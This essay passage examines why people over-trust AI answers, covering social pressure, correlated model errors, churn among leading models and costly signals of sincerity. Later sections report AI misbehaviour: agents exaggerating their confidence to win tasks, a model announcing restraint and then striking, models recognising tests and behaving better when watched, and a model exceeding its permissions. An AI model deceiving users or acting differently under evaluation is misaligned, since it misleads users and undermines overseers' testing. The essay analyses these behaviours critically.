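Users can check more than they do, and seeing others accept answers unchecked may make them check less. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates this possibility. In each round, each person does a task alone, accepts an AI system's answer or checks the answer first. A correct result is worth 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one nothing. The values of the three options are

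alone = p − (effort of doing the task),

accept = C + ½P − (effort of asking) + sπ,

check = C + ½P(1 + m) + W·e·p − (effort of asking) − (effort of checking).

C, P and W are the person's estimates of the chances that the AI's answer is correct, partly correct or wrong. p is her own chance of success, e is her chance of spotting a wrong answer, and m measures how well she can improve a partly correct one. The term sπ is the social pull, where π is the share of her contacts who accepted an answer without checking it in the last round and s is how strongly that affects her. People usually, but not always, choose the most valuable option.

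Suppose she thinks the AI is correct 60 per cent of the time, partly correct 20 per cent and wrong 20 per cent. Her p, e and m are all 0.5, and checking takes effort worth 0.05. Accepting is then worth 0.70 and checking 0.75, leaving out the effort of asking, which is the same for both. If these are her only two options, she checks 62 per cent of the time under the simulation's usual settings. Now suppose her opinion of the AI stays the same, but s is 0.3 and half of her colleagues accept answers unchecked. Accepting is now worth 0.85, and she checks 27 per cent of the time. If all her colleagues accept answers unchecked, she checks 8 per cent of the time.

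When each person's choice affects the others, a group can end up in one of two stable states. Biswas shows this with a simpler version in which everyone is alike and being careful has a fixed advantage, c. The share of people who accept answers unchecked, u, then settles where

u = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ(su − c))),

and θ is how consistently people choose the more valuable option. Two stable states are possible only if θs is greater than 4, and only for a limited range of c. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, for example, c must lie between about 0.26 and 0.34. If c is 0.3, an office where fewer than half the staff start by accepting answers unchecked settles at 7 per cent, while one where more than half do settles at 93 per cent. Their staff may be equally able and use the same AI.

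No such threshold appeared in the full simulation, where people differ and their trust changes with experience. Biswas varied s from 0 to 0.6 in a setting with hard tasks and a poor AI. The share of tasks on which people checked the AI fell smoothly from 29 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which would be harder to notice than a sudden drop. Groups that began with high trust ended with the same result as groups that began with low trust.

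The number of users could stay the same even as social pull rose from zero to its strongest level and the number of answers checked per thousand tasks fell from 290 to 2. People in the simulation find out whether an answer is right only by checking it, and unchecked use tends to leave too good an impression. So as checking declines, the group loses the information that might lead people to check more again.

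Learning from one another's results did not cause the overreliance. When Biswas removed the social pull but still let people learn from their contacts' experience, their opinions of the AI became more alike, yet they did not over-rely on it more often than before.

Biswas also tested three remedies with s at 0.3.

| Change | Share of tasks on which people check the AI | Average loss compared with the best choice |
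|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| People see others checking | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social pull reduced by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Effort of checking reduced by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see works better than making checking easier, but the test's settings favour that result. Seeing a colleague check an answer has a strength of 1.0, while seeing one accept an answer unchecked has a strength of only 0.3. Biswas reports that recovery was only partial at lower strengths.

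The simulation uses no data on real people's behaviour. It assumes that people become less willing to check AI answers when others use them unchecked, and calculates the consequences. Biswas acknowledges this and suggests measuring how often people check AI answers at work and whether they check less after seeing colleagues skip the check. Until someone measures this, s could be large, tiny or zero.

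### Does it help to ask several systems?

A person who distrusts user counts might put her question to several AI systems and take the most common answer. This works well if the systems make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 systems, two systems that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 systems, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

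Systems from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate systems, even when they came from different companies. A Google system and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the tests, which could make accurate systems in particular look more alike in their errors than they are. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has the wrong answer marked as correct on 30 of them. Two excellent systems give the true answer to all 30, and these count as 30 shared errors. Both also miss 50 other questions, each with three wrong options, and choose the same wrong option on 17 of them by chance. They then seem to agree on 47 of 80 errors, or about 59 per cent, without sharing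 any misconception. For two weaker systems that both miss 400 other questions, the same 30 faults would raise agreement only to about 38 per cent.

Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are. Tieman and Markou (2026) allow for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 systems on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 systems to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. Agreement was still above that level. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common, as measured by a file-compression program, and 0.09 for pairs with the fewest. The correction suits a study of why particular pairs fail together, but it removes the effect of mistakes that tempt all the systems,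 and those mistakes also affect someone who polls several of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much information a panel of systems provides. If k systems' errors have an average correlation of r, their answers are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli asked nine systems from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent systems. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports higher correlations for small systems that estimated unknown quantities: 0.59 between different systems and 0.91 between repeated answers from the same one. The table applies the formula to all three figures.

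| Answers collected | Nine systems' correlation, 0.39 | Different small systems, 0.59 | Same small system repeatedly, 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Asking the same small system again adds almost nothing. When the systems are different, the second and third together provide about half of the possible gain, and a panel of nine provides most of it.

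Agreement still told Kohli something. When all nine systems agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. They agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and their majority was right on 72 per cent overall, so it must have been right on about 63 per cent of the items that divided them. A split is therefore a useful warning. But if the systems had made their errors independently, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. (Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.)

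In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 systems was right on 98 per cent of the 305 multiple-choice questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. Systems that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Majority voting would still help a user who doesn't know which system is best. The systems averaged 74.6 per cent, so she would gain nearly ten percentage points by following the majority instead of picking a system at random, and only four of the 15 did better than the majority. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the best system alone was right 90.5 per cent of the time, but that is too harsh unless the user knows which system to choose.

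The researchers also examined the ten hardest questions. More votes could not have helped with some of them, because one contained a mistake, two depended on a document the systems had not seen, and at least one concerned a court ruling too recent for them to know about.

A vote among AI systems cannot succeed when every system is wrong, which happens more often than one might expect. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 systems in one comparison failed on 160 of about 12,000 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer systems on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent.

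Chen proves that this limit can't be calculated from how often pairs of systems fail together. Suppose three systems answer four questions. In one case, a different pair of systems fails on each of the first three questions, and no system fails on the fourth. In another, a different system fails on each of the first three, and all three fail on the fourth. In both cases, every system gets two questions wrong, and every pair fails together exactly once. But the majority is wrong on three questions in the first case and only one in the second.

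How many systems need to agree also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 systems to choose thresholds for cases where wrongly accepting something does more or less harm than wrongly rejecting it. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together might reasonably check with a pharmacist if four systems answer yes and one answers no.

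### How long does a good choice stay good?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of how capable AI systems are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

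A median stay of seven weeks would give a leader only an 8 per cent chance of leading for six months straight, if it were equally likely to lose its place in any week. A recommendation made last winter is therefore unlikely to be for the current leader. Popularity counts can be even more out of date. Hugging Face's likes accumulate from the day of release, so a system that gained 900 likes over three years ranks above one that gained 300 last month. Published research lags too. The Colombian study, dated October 2026, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although Chen had already tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by June.

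In the flood example, everyone who planted in the old month lost the harvest. A person who keeps using last year's leading system loses much less, because the system still works as well as it did when she chose it. Because the leading system changes quickly, popularity is a poor guide to which one is best, but it can still help her find one that is good enough for tasks whose results users can judge.

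That reasoning fails if the system changes while its name stays the same. Two of the Reddit posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues quote are complaints that GPT-4 had suddenly become worse, and the writer of one said that it now misunderstood simple requests that had always worked. These posts don't establish that OpenAI had changed anything. Overloaded computers, a run of bad luck or a slightly different request could give the same impression, and the researchers did not test the system.

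If a company did make such a change, everyone's experience with the system could become outdated at once, and only people who were still checking its answers could find out. Suppose an office gives an assistant 1,000 tasks a day, and an update raises its rate of serious errors from 1 to 5 per cent. If staff check 29 per cent of the answers and recognise every error, they will find about 15 errors a day instead of about 3, and would notice the change within a day or two. If they check 0.2 per cent, they will find one error every ten days instead of one every fifty, and could go on recommending the assistant for months.

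## Can costly displays show sincerity, and can an AI system give them?

Suppose a trader tells the newcomer to the manioc village that his roots need no treatment. He has roots to sell, and she can't test for slow poisoning. But she can ask him to boil some and eat them in front of her, and if he refuses, she has reason to doubt that he believes his own claim. Success, deference and popularity help her judge who is likely to be right, while this test helps her judge whether the trader is sincere.

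### Why eating the mushroom persuades

*The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (Henrich, 2009) gives an evolutionary account of this kind of test. People can easily profess beliefs they don't hold, and so mislead anyone who learns from them. Henrich argues that natural selection therefore favoured learners who gave extra weight to credibility-enhancing displays, which are acts that would be too costly for someone who didn't hold the professed belief. His standard example, as Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues retell it in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), is a person who says that a mushroom is edible. If the person is right, eating it does no harm, but someone who thought it poisonous would expect to suffer.

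The act separates the two kinds of speaker if

cost to a sincere person < gain from persuading others < cost to an insincere person,

where each cost is what that person expects to lose. Suppose persuading others is worth 10. A believer expects to lose 1 by eating a dull mushroom, and a liar expects to lose 50. The believer will eat it and the liar won't. If persuading others is worth 60, the liar will eat it too, and the act shows nothing. If eating costs even the believer 15, neither will eat it for a gain of 10, so a refusal shows nothing either. What matters is the difference between the two costs, and a sincere person may even profit from the act.

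Real displays distinguish sincere people from insincere ones less reliably. If 80 per cent of sincere people and 20 per cent of insincere people would eat the mushroom, seeing someone eat it multiplies the odds that they are sincere by 4. If all sincere people and 95 per cent of insincere people would say the mushroom is safe, hearing someone say so multiplies the odds by only 1.05.

Proof that someone is sincere doesn't make their belief true. If people who honestly recommend mushrooms are right 70 per cent of the time, a learner with no other evidence should be 70 per cent confident after the display, however dramatic it was. The manioc trader may eat his boiled roots every day for years, and feed them to his children, because he has never connected them with goitre.

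Henrich also built a model of how such displays affect a population. Learners in it attend to displays but also prefer successful people, and a costly practice makes its followers less successful. The model has two stable states: either everyone holds the belief and performs the costly practice, or nobody does. A much simpler model shows why. Let p be the share of people who believe and perform the practice, v the persuasive force of their displays and c the extent to which the practice's cost discourages imitation. Then the share in the next generation is

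p' = p + p(1 − p)(vp − c).

With v at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the practice spreads to everyone if more than 20 per cent of people follow it at the start, because learners then see enough displays to outweigh the cost. If fewer do, it disappears. The equation does not depend on whether the belief is true. A group can therefore keep up a painful ritual indefinitely, because each generation has seen how sincerely the previous one believed in it.

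### Who sells more solar panels?

Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign that ran in Connecticut from 2012 to 2015. It offered households a group price on solar panels for a limited time, and a volunteer "ambassador" in each town encouraged residents to take part. In 58 towns with 1.4 million residents, ambassadors who installed panels through the campaign recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than ambassadors who didn't. (A near-final draft gave 38 per cent in 56 towns, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the details of the analysis.)

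Ambassadors who bought panels may have been more enthusiastic, or may have lived in towns with better installers. The researchers therefore used roof suitability, since ambassadors could install panels only on suitable roofs, and a roof's shade and angle are unlikely to be related to how hard its owner campaigns. Using only the differences in installation that suitability predicted, the researchers estimate in the draft that an ambassador's installation brought in about 27 more households per town, compared with 19 in the ordinary analysis.

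This method controls for enthusiasm better than for knowledge. An ambassador with a sunny roof who goes through the whole process can then answer her neighbours' questions about permits and bills. She may persuade them because she knows more, rather than because they conclude that she is sincere.

Three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 participants help separate these explanations. In the first, 200 people read the same appeal from an ambassador who either had or hadn't installed panels. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their likelihood of installing panels at 5.1 if he had and 4.0 if he hadn't.

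The second experiment, with 399 people, added a remark that the reader had supposedly overheard the ambassador make in confidence. People's average likelihood was 4.9 when he privately thought solar panels were worthwhile but hadn't installed them, and 2.5 when he had installed them but privately thought they weren't worthwhile. Once people had this more direct evidence of his beliefs, whether he had installed panels made little difference. This is good evidence that people had used the installation mainly as a clue to his beliefs, as Henrich's theory says, and weren't just rewarding him for consistency. A third experiment found a smaller effect for four less common behaviours, including buying carbon offsets and replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants.

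All three experiments measured what people said they would do after reading about a stranger. The Connecticut data show what people bought, but lack random assignment. Each kind of evidence makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

### The climate scientist's large house

People who don't follow their own advice can lose a lot of credibility. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) describes two online surveys by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, with about 3,000 American participants in all. Participants read about a leading climate researcher who advised an audience to use less energy and whose own habits were revealed when someone asked about them. On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.55 if he used little energy at home and 0.00 if he used a lot. *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints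 affect their audience’s policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) gives these figures and reports a repetition with 3,646 people, in which the averages were 0.51 and 0.07.

Part of the gap comes from how the scale was written. One of its six statements is that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and people could hardly agree with that after reading about his enormous energy bill. That statement alone could have produced a gap of at most 0.33, if everyone had moved from one extreme to the other. So at least 0.22 of the original gap of 0.55 must come from the other five statements, on things such as the quality of his advice and his authority on climate science.

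Audiences minded the researcher's high energy use at home more than frequent flying, although flying accounts for far more of a researcher's emissions, as Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* points out. Perhaps people excused the flights as part of the job. Buying carbon offsets helped the researcher's credibility but did not fully restore it.

A researcher's large house is also weaker evidence of insincerity than a refusal to eat a mushroom. One household's emissions make no noticeable difference to the climate, so a researcher can be certain that emissions are dangerous and still gain almost nothing from cutting his own. But someone who believes the claims about solar panels expects to save money by installing them. The inequality fits the panels better than the energy bill, but people responded strongly to both.

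In a second study in 2019, Attari and colleagues found that a researcher who had reformed his behaviour recovered much of the lost credibility.

### Parents, priests and belief

Henrich's theory is most widely used to explain religion, where no one can check the claims directly. In two studies, Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester asked Americans how far the parents or other caregivers who raised them had acted on their religious beliefs. People who remembered more such acts were more likely to believe in God and more certain of it, even after allowing for how much religious teaching they had received overall. Lanman stressed in an interview with PsyPost that the link is probabilistic, since some people see many displays and reject religion while others see few and embrace it.

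These studies can't show that the parents' acts caused the belief. Religious adults may remember their parents as more devout, and devout parents may differ from others in many ways besides their displays.

Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018), in *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, randomly assigned 185 Irish Catholics to read an article about a priest who sacrificed his life for others, one about sexual abuse by clergy and the Church's complicity in it, or one about cooking. Neither religious article significantly affected stated belief, Catholic identity, rejection of Christianity or a reaction-time measure of whether people associated religious words with reality.

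Participants' memories of their parents' displays did predict all three kinds of stated religiosity. Each extra point on the scale of parental displays went with about half a point more on the belief scale. But these memories did not predict the reaction times, and participants described their parents only after answering questions about their own faith. Both facts are compatible with devout people remembering, or reporting, their childhoods differently.

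The experiment rules out only a large effect. Compared with the cookery article, the article about the priest's sacrifice had an estimated effect on belief of between about 4 points lower and 7 points higher, on a scale where people typically differed from the average by about 16. The participants had also stayed Catholic through more than two decades of scandal, so one more story was unlikely to change their minds. Watching a parent give up Sunday mornings for years might still affect belief, even if reading one article does not.

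### What does an AI system have to lose?

An AI system that tells a user a mushroom is safe can't eat it. If the user falls ill, the system feels nothing and loses nothing. The simplest argument against AI displays is that a display shows sincerity only if it costs an insincere speaker more than a sincere one, and for the AI system the cost is zero in both cases.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) makes a related argument about competence. It uses "costly signals" to mean high-quality output, such as a working script, and argues that an AI system can dilute any such signal with cheap talk, including a mere appearance of competence. The person then has to do the checking. A long legal memo used to be some evidence that its author had spent days on research. An AI system can write one in seconds, with invented citations like those in the Colombian study, so the effort a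 document seems to have taken is no longer a useful cue.

Reputation might supply the missing cost. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent that earns a payment whenever a user delegates a task to it, whatever the outcome. The user learns how well it performs only by delegating. The agent can exaggerate its confidence to win the task, and its only reason for restraint is that a failure may cost it future work. In a simple version, exaggerating doesn't pay if

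chance that the user notices a failure × value of the future work lost > gain from winning this task.

If exaggerating wins a task worth 1 and being caught loses future work worth 20, the user must have more than a 5 per cent chance of noticing for reputation to deter exaggeration. If her chance is only 2 per cent, as it might be for bad legal advice, the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than the gain. Reputation therefore becomes less effective as tasks get harder for the user to check, even though she needs it most for those tasks.

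Such models also assume that the agent values future work. A company does because it gets paid for that work. An AI system acts as if it values future work only if its training produced that tendency, and an outsider can't assume that it did.

A statement can be credible without being costly. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in economic theory, free and unenforceable messages can carry information when the speaker and the listener want similar enough things. It adds that a reliable record or repeated dealings can also make such messages credible. A navigation app risks nothing by recommending a road, but its users can still believe it because they have no reason to think it benefits from sending them the wrong way.

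One could also argue that an AI system makes a costly display when it gives up something it pursues. Suppose an agent has 100 credits for a task and stakes 30 on a claim, losing them if the claim is false. If its goal is to finish the task and it needs the credits to finish, staking them looks much like eating the mushroom. The same could apply to an agent that abandoned a goal or accepted being switched off.

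An observer can't judge an AI system's display without knowing what the system wants. Everyone knows that people try to avoid poison, but an AI system that accepts being switched off may be putting a principle above its own continuation, or it may have no preference about continuing and so be giving up nothing. The system's own account of its preferences doesn't settle this, because it is the kind of easily made claim that a display is supposed to back up.

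### Do AI systems act as they say?

Researchers have borrowed a distinction from economics to compare what AI systems say with what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines stated preferences as the principles a system gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions about concrete cases.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 AI systems in *Mind the Gap*. They asked each system to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and ranked the values by its answers. They then presented 3,000 dilemmas in which the possible actions reflected different values, and ranked the values again by the system's choices. The correlation between the two rankings depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed.

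When the systems had to pick a side every time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could answer the general questions with "equal preference" or "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the ranking of stated values then left out weak preferences. The two rankings ordered a given pair of values the same way roughly 57 per cent of the time in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. When systems could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to about zero or below.

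That last result doesn't mean that these systems contradict themselves. If a system answers "depends" to 95 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain for ranking 16 values, or about one for each of the 120 pairs. But the result does affect the argument about sacrifice, because if a system has no firm preference between two values, nobody can say which one it would be a sacrifice to give up. In the general comparisons, between 48 and 100 per cent of a system's answers were neutral.

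Some evidence suggests that larger or more capable systems are more consistent. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether systems made the same choice once the question spelled out the values behind each action, and larger systems generally did so more often. Mahajan and colleagues found a link between capability and consistency under only one of the three procedures, the one that raised Llama's correlation. They also tried putting a system's own ranking of values in its instructions before the dilemmas, but this rarely helped and made Anthropic's Claude systems less consistent.

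"Revealed" is too strong a word here. Shoppers reveal preferences by spending money, but these systems gave written answers to written dilemmas, and nothing happened as a result. The studies compare two kinds of statement, one more specific than the other.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to testing conduct. In its simulated nuclear crises, AI systems announced an intended action each turn before choosing their real one, and rivals could compare the two. At low stakes, one system's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, was so consistently restrained in open-ended matches that opponents learned they could escalate safely against it, which put it at a disadvantage within the game.

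In another scenario, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced an action rated 350 for escalation and took one rated 80. On turn 19 it announced an action rated 725 and carried out a strike rated 1,000. An observer who treated the turns as similar trials would have put the probability of restraint on turn 19 at about 95 per cent (19/20, by Laplace's rule of succession). A good record helps predict behaviour on similar occasions, but turn 19 was evidently different. People can also behave well until the stakes change, but those who know them usually have some idea of what would tempt them.

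Another weakness of all such tests is that an AI system may recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues examined this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, the best system they studied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. The figure for the human comparison group was 92 per cent.

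Recognising a test doesn't prove that a system behaves differently in it, but if the system does, the testers' error can be large. Suppose a system does something harmful in 1 per cent of the conversations it treats as real, and never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 80 per cent of tests, then 10,000 test conversations will contain about 20 harmful acts instead of 100, and the testers will conclude that the system is five times safer than it is. Running more conversations of the same kind won't correct the figure. Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A system that launches missiles in an obvious war game may just be playing the game, so its conduct there is weak evidence of how it would advise a real government.

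### Costly acts by the companies

Companies that make AI systems do have things to lose, including money, staff and customers. *Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies research on international relations to these companies. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that exposes the sender to political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. Henrich's idea is slightly different, because it concerns what someone would lose by doing something they didn't believe in, rather than by failing to follow through.

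| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promises to test and evaluate AI systems |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them later | Investment in AI systems that people can interpret more easily |

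To judge whether an expense shows sincerity, one has to compare it with what a less sincere company would have spent. A testing facility that cost a hundred million dollars may impress the public, but if it also helps the company sell more reliable software, a company that cared nothing for safety would build it too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly assesses every signal of good intentions by how difficult it is to send without doing what it stands for. By that standard, publishing a list of principles is easy to fake. Giving outside testers free access is harder to fake, because they may publish what they find.

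On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the system had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Shelving the release presumably cost OpenAI sales and gave its competitors time, so it is better evidence of caution than a statement about the importance of safety would be.

How much better this evidence is depends on what a careless company would have done. Even a careless company might shelve a system that exceeds its permissions, because the system might delete a customer's files or break into someone else's computers, and the lawsuits could cost more than the delay. If 90 per cent of careful companies and 50 per cent of careless ones would have shelved such a system, the decision multiplies the odds that OpenAI is careful by 1.8. If only 10 per cent of careless companies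 would have shelved it, the decision multiplies the odds by 9. Outsiders don't know the test results or the sales forecasts, so they can't tell which figure is closer. OpenAI could also recover part of the cost by releasing a corrected version later.

The news that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it had behaved should raise a user's trust in the company but lower her trust in the system. People can easily confuse the two because they use the company's name for both, but the company's caution is not evidence that the system is safe.

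Anthropic's withdrawn promise involves a different mechanism, tying hands. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was an if-then commitment, which Karnofsky (2024) presents in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* as a way to prepare for risks from AI without slowing AI down unnecessarily.

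A conditional pledge costs a company almost nothing until the condition arises, so a company can make one whether or not it intends to keep it. After that, the pledge restrains the company only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. If pausing would cost a company five billion dollars, and breaking its pledge to pause would cost it one billion in lost staff and customers, the pledge doesn't help predict what the company will do. Anthropic evidently judged that it could bear the consequences of dropping its pledge.

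That doesn't show Anthropic was insincere when it made the promise. A company that truly fears dangerous AI might decide that pausing alone, while less careful rivals continue, would make things worse. A company that only wanted good publicity would also drop the pledge once it became inconvenient, and would probably give the same reason. Since either kind of company could act this way, the withdrawal is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives than about the reliability of its promises. Outsiders now have reason to trust its other voluntary commitments less, along with similar ones from its competitors, unless breaking them carries a penalty. Changing the policy openly was still better than ignoring it in secret, because people who had relied on the pledge could adjust.

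In June 2026 Anthropic called on the leading AI companies to slow down or temporarily pause their most advanced research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that, days earlier, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly one trillion dollars. The timing doesn't prove anything about the company's motive. But a company gives up far less by asking everyone to pause than by pausing alone, and one near the front of the field could benefit if its rivals agreed. Stopping its own work while others continued would have been a sign of sincerity that is much harder to fake.

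If the findings about climate researchers carry over to companies, a company that has lost credibility could regain much of it by changing what it does. But a company that sincerely believes its system is safe could still be wrong. If the company has trained the system to tell users that it values honesty, the system will probably say so whether or not the training made it honest, so the statement adds almost no evidence beyond the company's own word.

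Some commitments would give users evidence about the system itself. Suppose a company charges 5 dollars a task and promises to pay 10,000 dollars for every serious error. If its system makes one such error in 10,000 tasks, the promise costs the company an average of 1 dollar a task. If the system makes one in 100, the promise costs 100 dollars a task, and the company can't afford to offer it for long. The guarantee is therefore evidence that the system is reliable, provided that customers can recognise the errors and prove them. If only one serious error in a hundred comes to light, the maker of the unreliable system also pays just 1 dollar a task.
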